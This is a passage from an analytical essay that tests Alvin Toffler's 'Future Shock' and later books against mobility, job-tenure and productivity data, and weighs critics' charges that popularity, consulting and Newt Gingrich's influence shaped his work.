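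Several writers think the greatest changes came earlier. Curry cites the economist Robert Gordon, who argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that inventions of the early twentieth century, from the car to the washing machine, transformed life far more than computers and telecommunications did later. The unsigned 1971 essay had made a similar case within a year of Toffler's book. Between 1890 and 1930, large numbers of people acquired electric light, central heating, telephones, cars, films and radio. Its author thought that television, by comparison, only strengthened what radio had begun, and that mass air travel had much less social effect than mass rail travel almost a century before. There is no agreed way to compare the effects of different inventions, but these examples make it hard to assume that the latest changes are always the largest.

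Toffler had better evidence on how quickly products spread, because it compared the same measurement in two periods. Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute measured the time between an electrical appliance's first sale and its peak production. It averaged thirty-four years for appliances introduced before 1920, such as the vacuum cleaner and the refrigerator, and eight years for those introduced between 1939 and 1959. But the later group included the electric frying pan, a much smaller purchase than a refrigerator, and the earlier appliances could not spread widely until most homes had electricity.

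### Moving house and changing jobs

Toffler's idea of transience is easier to test, because government surveys have tracked two parts of it for decades. He thought moving house was perhaps the most psychologically significant kind of movement, and he reported that 36.6 million Americans had moved in the year to March 1968. He added that one American in five had moved in each year since 1948. That rate was high, but it had stayed the same for twenty years, so it shows no acceleration.

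The share of Americans who moved in a year then fell. Census Bureau surveys put it below 10 percent by 2019 and at about 8 percent in the early 2020s, less than half the rate that alarmed Toffler. One of his examples was a department-store executive who had moved twenty-eight times in twenty-six years of marriage. Toffler admitted that this was atypical but said thousands of similar families moved about every two years and that their numbers were multiplying. He took these mobile professionals for "people of the future", but most Americans did not come to move as often as they did.

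The figures for jobs are less clear. Toffler cited a government survey in which American workers had held their current jobs for an average of 4.2 years, down from 4.6 three years earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found a median of 4.6 years with the same employer in 2014 and 3.9 years in 2024. The comparison is rough because the survey question has changed, and today's workforce is older, which tends to lengthen the average. But over more than half a century, job tenure has risen and fallen within a range of about one year. A steady rise in transience would have shortened it much more.

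Toffler wrote that it "makes little difference" whether the measured rate of job turnover is rising, because the statistics miss transfers between departments of the same firm. He had a point about transfers, but he used the statistics when they supported him and then said that they hardly mattered, which is the habit Naughton complained of. People may well replace their phones and clothes faster than their grandparents did, but that is a much smaller claim than Toffler's claim about homes, jobs and friendships.

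### Numbness and stagnation

Writing in 2023, Gioia agrees with Toffler that people are getting sicker, and points to rising depression, suicide and addiction. But he thinks Toffler got the cause backwards, and blames numbness. He says devices are so simple that people manage them with a swipe, and algorithms show them almost the same things from one day to the next, a condition he calls "information underload". He also thinks culture has stalled, citing among other things the 2023 Cannes film festival, where he says the hottest star was the 80-year-old Harrison Ford in a role from four decades earlier. He therefore wants more change, in culture rather than technology.

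Gioia's argument usefully challenges the assumption that new gadgets mean a changing culture, but it is no better supported than Toffler's, because his film stars and popular song are also just illustrations. He also separates numbness from future shock more sharply than Toffler did. Toffler listed depression and apathy among the symptoms, and the overloaded soldiers he described became listless and withdrawn. One fell asleep under machine-gun fire. A defender could therefore count Gioia's glazed phone users as victims of future shock, but if agitation and numbness both confirm the theory, it is hard to say what behaviour would count against it.

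### Fast technology, slower society

Curry also went too far when he wrote in 2020 that even digital innovation was slowing, as markets matured and the long run of improvement in computer chips came to an end. Progress in artificial intelligence has since made that judgement out of date. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its own model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Toffler's picture of rapidly advancing technology fits at least this field well.

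The wider economy has changed far more slowly. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour had risen 2.1 percent in a year, an ordinary rate and at the low end of the range for the previous two years. The two measures are very different, and productivity may pick up once firms have reorganised their work around the new tools. But that reorganisation takes time, and so do new laws, training and habits. Toffler was too quick to infer the pace of people's lives from the speed of machines. American households were moving house less often even as their computers improved.

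## Did popularity and paid work distort the futurism?

Some critics attribute the unevenness of Toffler's evidence to his writing for a mass audience and making his living from it. They often combine two complaints, that the work was popular and that it was commercial. Neither would make any of his claims false. His figures on how fast refrigerators spread would be no better or worse in an academic journal. Envy may also have played a part in the criticism. The Washington Examiner's *Remembering Alvin Toffler, 1928-2016* (2016), whose writer admits to having scoffed at him, remarks that the "smart guys" who found Toffler an easy target were not selling millions of books themselves.

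Still, a writer who depends on customers has a reason to tell them what they want to hear. A more serious charge is that Toffler's message changed with his audience.

### What the Tofflers sold

*Future Shock* sold at least six million copies, and Toffler's website claimed 15 million. The publisher issued the paperback in six colours. Gioia, who bought the purple one as a schoolboy, thinks this was brilliant because the book seemed to have changed each time you saw someone reading it. He also asks why anyone who believed change was a disease would make it worse with such a stunt. The publisher was responsible for the covers, but Toffler could be sensational too. He began an early chapter with Ricky Gallant, a Canadian boy who died at eleven with hardened arteries and wrinkled skin, even though the boy's rare disease had nothing to do with the pace of society.

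Toffler appeared on Johnny Carson's *The Tonight Show* and other talk shows, and Orson Welles narrated a documentary based on *Future Shock*. After *The Third Wave*, the Tofflers received many invitations to give well-paid lectures. In 1996 they co-founded Toffler Associates, a consultancy that advised companies and governments. The firm cannot have shaped the trilogy, because all three books had been out for years, though Toffler's earlier corporate studies could have. But he advised AT&T, then a monopoly, to break itself up, which the company was unlikely to want to hear.

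Rushkoff, in *Why Futurists Suck*, compares futurists to a shady fortune-teller who foresees a terrible illness so that she can sell her client herbs. He was writing about the internet pundits of his day, but the comparison also fits Toffler well, since he diagnosed a disease of change and later sold advice on coping with it. In his favour, he had already put his remedies in the book, where anyone who bought the paperback could read them, and the largest of them called for public institutions rather than consultants.

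*Creating a New Civilization* is harder to defend. By 1994 the Tofflers had fallen into relative obscurity, and shops were selling off their previous book, *War and Anti-War*, at a discount. Then Newt Gingrich, a Republican who had admired them for more than twenty years, became Speaker of the House of Representatives. The Progress and Freedom Foundation, run by a close associate of his, commissioned the book as a short guide to the Tofflers' ideas. Gingrich wrote the foreword, and it became a bestseller. In *Computers & Their Discontents*, a review for *Commentary*, Daniel Silver (1995) called the book "retread material" from their earlier work and "basically an extended pamphlet". He could not see how the modest productivity gains that companies expected from computers would bring about the cultural change the Tofflers confidently predicted.

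Silver was mostly right about the recycling, although the Tofflers wrote two new chapters. The Slovak reviewer Juraj Hvorecký (1998) complained that the book had few facts, many hypotheses and no references to scholarly work. He suggested it might help to know that the Tofflers had written it for politicians, who never bothered much with facts. He advised readers to judge the couple by their longer books.

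### Did the message follow the audience?

Naughton noticed in 1980 that *Future Shock* had stressed the harm done by change, whereas *The Third Wave* stressed the harm done by not changing things quickly enough. He added that the difference did not seem to trouble Toffler. But Toffler had announced the shift in the later book's introduction.

The two positions are also compatible, since a family can move house too often while the local school changes too slowly. Toffler had already complained in 1970 that schools "face backwards towards a dying system" and were preparing children for an industrial world that would soon be gone.

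Toffler's change of emphasis would have been an odd way to make money. Naughton reported that *Future Shock* was "still selling like hot cakes", so a writer who cared only about sales could have written another book of warnings. Companies may have preferred optimism, since they would probably rather pay for a lecture on opportunities than one on illness. But Naughton accused Toffler of inconsistency, not of changing his views to please clients.

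The friendship with Gingrich is better evidence of outside influence. Gingrich was teaching at a college in Georgia when he travelled to Chicago in 1971 to hear Toffler speak, and the two later began meeting regularly. Jeff Eisenach, the director of the Progress and Freedom Foundation, told John Judis for the 1995 profile in The New Republic that Gingrich had influenced the Tofflers as much as they had influenced him. Eisenach said Alvin's views had become "more clearly libertarian" and more sceptical of what government could do. He knew both men well, but his foundation had commissioned the Tofflers' book, and it suited him to present Toffler as an ally.

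Toffler's books partly support Eisenach. In 1970 Toffler wanted a public agency to screen inventions, and in 1980 he favoured strict environmental regulation. By 1990 he was writing that the state "is in business to stay in power".

But Toffler kept disagreeing with Republicans, sometimes in person. When Ronald Reagan's Domestic Policy Council told him that the country had to get rid of the welfare system, he replied that it would need a replacement. He told Judis that he preferred President Clinton's plan to give workers training vouchers over Gingrich's plan to leave training to the states. The Tofflers quarrelled repeatedly with Gingrich over abortion and school prayer, and wrote that free-market ideas "twisted into rigid theological dogmas" were an inadequate response to the Third Wave. People also change their minds through years of conversation with a friend, which is different from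 adjusting a message to sell it.

Gingrich took only what he liked from the Tofflers. In 1972 Congress had set up an Office of Technology Assessment to study the long-term effects of proposed laws, a step towards the screening that *Future Shock* called for. Gingrich shut it down soon after becoming Speaker, as Farhad Manjoo recalls in *Why We Need to Pick Up Alvin Toffler's Torch* (The New York Times, 2016).

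Judis, an admirer of Toffler, makes the most convincing case that success damaged Toffler's work. He thought that praise from abroad and attention from Washington had done the writing no good, and that *Powershift* was the weakest book of the trilogy. He disliked its awkward coinages, such as "cognitariat", and its phrases that sounded as if they came from the lecture circuit. He also thought Toffler was trying to reflect the political fashions of the 1980s. Toffler had described the state as losing power in *The Third Wave*, but now he warned that it might "shrink the individual to zero", even though, as Judis points out, bureaucratic power was already under attack.

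Toffler had once been more willing to contradict his readers. In the 1960s many Americans feared that big organisations were turning them into interchangeable parts. He told them in *Future Shock* that regimentation was not the problem and that they should ask whether they could survive freedom. Judis compares Toffler in *Powershift* to the social critics of that earlier time, who attacked a danger just as it was fading.

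However, Judis says only that Gingrich was "perhaps" the influence, and parts of *Powershift* would have annoyed Gingrich's voters. Christian fundamentalists top its list of threats. Toffler also rejected the tax breaks for poor city districts that Jack Kemp, a leading Republican, had championed. Toffler followed political fashion on the large question of the role of the state but did not adopt the rest of the Republican programme.

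Toffler often had no need to adjust his message, because it appealed to people with very different politics. A party reformer in Beijing and a Republican in Georgia could each believe that history was on his side. Mikhail Gorbachev and the Chinese party leader Zhao Ziyang both sought the Tofflers' advice. Ladislav Hohoš (1998), a Slovak writer, reports that *The Third Wave* became required reading in China, and that an unauthorised translation by a Communist Party institute circulated among Slovak intellectuals in the last years of communist rule.

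Toffler had that broad appeal partly because he was vague. When Luu checked the track records of well-known futurists, he found most of Toffler's predictions too vague to score. Readers can fit a vague forecast to almost any programme, so the author hardly has to change it for a new audience.

### Complaints from other futurists

Futurists had reason to resent the Tofflers' success, because the public judged the whole field by it. Slaughter (2001), in *From future shock to social foresight*, complains that the couple became "mediagenic" and earned "a handsome living with their speculations". He thinks the study of the future was slow to develop partly because many futurists moved from building the discipline to "lucrative private consulting".

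Slaughter (2004), in *Beyond the Mundane*, calls pop futurism "eminently marketable, but largely bereft of theory or insight". He says pop futurists seldom ask what will stay the same, take existing social relations for granted, and look for hope in wealth and new gadgets. He gives *Future Shock* as an example, along with the *Megatrends* books by the American trend-spotter John Naisbitt. The description fits Toffler's lack of interest in who controls technology, but not his "stability zones" or his plan to screen inventions. Slaughter admired Toffler's proposals, especially those on education.

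Slaughter's account of what happened to Toffler's proposals is more damaging than the label "pop futurism". Organisers in Hawaii tried one proposal by polling citizens on the futures they expected and wanted. Actors performed the resulting scenarios on television, and viewers voted. Some American teachers also ran successful courses on the future in the 1970s and 1980s, but Slaughter found no lasting foundations beneath them. Schools dropped many of the courses in the Reagan and Thatcher years. Toffler had inspired people to take up the subject without giving them enough to build on. Slaughter does not show that the Tofflers' consulting caused this, and without *Future Shock* there might have been fewer courses to drop. He also wants serious futurists to learn from pop futurism how to be accessible and appealing.

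Curry is more concerned with what other people did with the idea. He borrows two terms from fellow futurists. A "used future" is an image of the future taken from someone else, whose theory of change has not matched events. An "empty future" never had such a theory, so anyone can fill it with a business plan or a political ambition. Curry thinks *Future Shock* has become both. Speakers at corporate events and consultants pitching for work keep repeating that change is speeding up and everyone is overloaded, and he is fairly sure that almost none of them have read the book.

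By these definitions *Future Shock* cannot really be both "used" and "empty", because Toffler had a theory of how change leads to illness. The book is better described as "used", while "empty" fits the slogan that consultants made of it. Toffler is only partly to blame for the slogan, although he coined many easily repeated phrases. Curry exempts *The Third Wave* from both labels and thinks it still helps to explain the politics of populism.

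Bohuslav Blažek objected that the Tofflers did not teach readers their methods. In his preface to a Czech edition of the couple's work, Blažek (2001), *Jak spoluvytvářet novou civilizaci* ("How to help create a new civilisation"), contrasts them with two futurists who gave the public methods it could use. Herman Kahn, an American strategist, developed scenario writing, and Robert Jungk, an Austrian writer, devised workshops in which ordinary people could discuss the future. Blažek thought the Tofflers were still prophets who dazzled people with finished results, which they "sell" in books and lectures.

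Blažek then defends them by working out the method they had never described. He says they asked which people and institutions would benefit from the possibilities of electronics and which would feel threatened, rather than what electronics would cause. They had looked at factories in a similar way. Factories needed workers who were free to leave the countryside, but who would then give up some freedom by all starting and stopping work at the same time. This is a fair description of the best parts of *The Third Wave*. But Blažek had to reconstruct the method, which supports his complaint that they sold results and left readers to guess how they had reached them.

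In *Alvin Toffler and Technolatry*, an attack in a New Zealand student newspaper, McDavitt (1973) said that ninety percent of Toffler's references were to people such as Kahn ("a career technocrat"), behavioural scientists, and professors living on federal research grants. The Toronto sociologist Max Dublin also criticised Kahn, among others, in his 1991 book *Futurehype*, which Publishers Weekly calls a "masterful and enjoyable debunking". According to reviews reproduced on AbeBooks, Dublin held that most predictions by futurists turn out to be false, and that false predictions do harm by making people feel that a particular future is inevitable. Toffler risked giving that impression whenever he described the Third Wave as "thundering" in, even though he also told readers that they could steer it.

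### The case for the Tofflers

Judis subtitled his profile "In Defense of the Tofflers". He conceded that they did not rank with Tocqueville or Max Weber as thinkers, but he called them "serious students of economic history" and placed them closer to the sociologist Daniel Bell and the management writer Peter Drucker than to Naisbitt. When people called them popularisers, he replied that the ideas they turned into slogans were usually their own. Alvin had been among the first to write about home offices, flexible hours and the merging of computers, televisions and telephones. Some of his forecasts were less bold. He wrote in 1980 that home computers would soon cost little more than a television set, but several companies had been selling such machines since 1977.

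Besides selling books, Toffler worked with politicians from both parties long before Gingrich made him famous again. In 1975 two members of Congress, Charles Rose and John Culver, held a conference on anticipatory democracy, Toffler's plan for involving the public in long-range planning, and made him the featured speaker. When they wanted a Republican to attend, he suggested Gingrich, who had not yet won a seat. Rose later founded the Congressional Clearinghouse on the Future, which Al Gore, a Democrat, chaired in the 1980s.

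William Bennett, a former education secretary, mocked futurists by asking why they wrote books instead of playing the stock market. But Toffler called himself a social critic rather than a forecaster, according to Hohoš. In an interview quoted by Encyclopedia.com, he said he wanted to "open up the reader's mind" to other ways of thinking about politics and society, because he thought that helped people adapt. He was not embarrassed by his sales, and liked to say that *Future Shock* was the first book for intellectuals to reach a mass readership. His description of himself as a social critic answers Bennett only in part, since his books are full of forecasts, some with dates and percentages, and many readers bought them for that reason.

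Manjoo blames the field's bad name mainly on people who came after Toffler. From the 1980s, marketers took over futurism and used the conference circuit to promote predictions about products, until it "became a joke, not a science". Manjoo thinks this was a loss because governments had stopped planning far ahead just as technology was remaking politics and work. The column relies heavily on Amy Webb, the founder of a forecasting company, who would benefit from a revival of the field. It also overstates the difference between Toffler and the marketers, since he was giving paid lectures in the same decade, although he was selling a theory of history rather than someone's product. A reply on the website Afflictor counters that more intelligent people than ever are studying the future, many of whom call themselves economists, political scientists or technologists.

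John Schroeter edited *After Shock*, a collection of essays marking the fiftieth anniversary of *Future Shock* in 2020. Its contributors included Ray Kurzweil, the astronomer Martin Rees and the computer scientist Alan Kay. Curry wrote his criticism of *Future Shock* for this collection, and thought his essay was probably more sceptical than many of the others.
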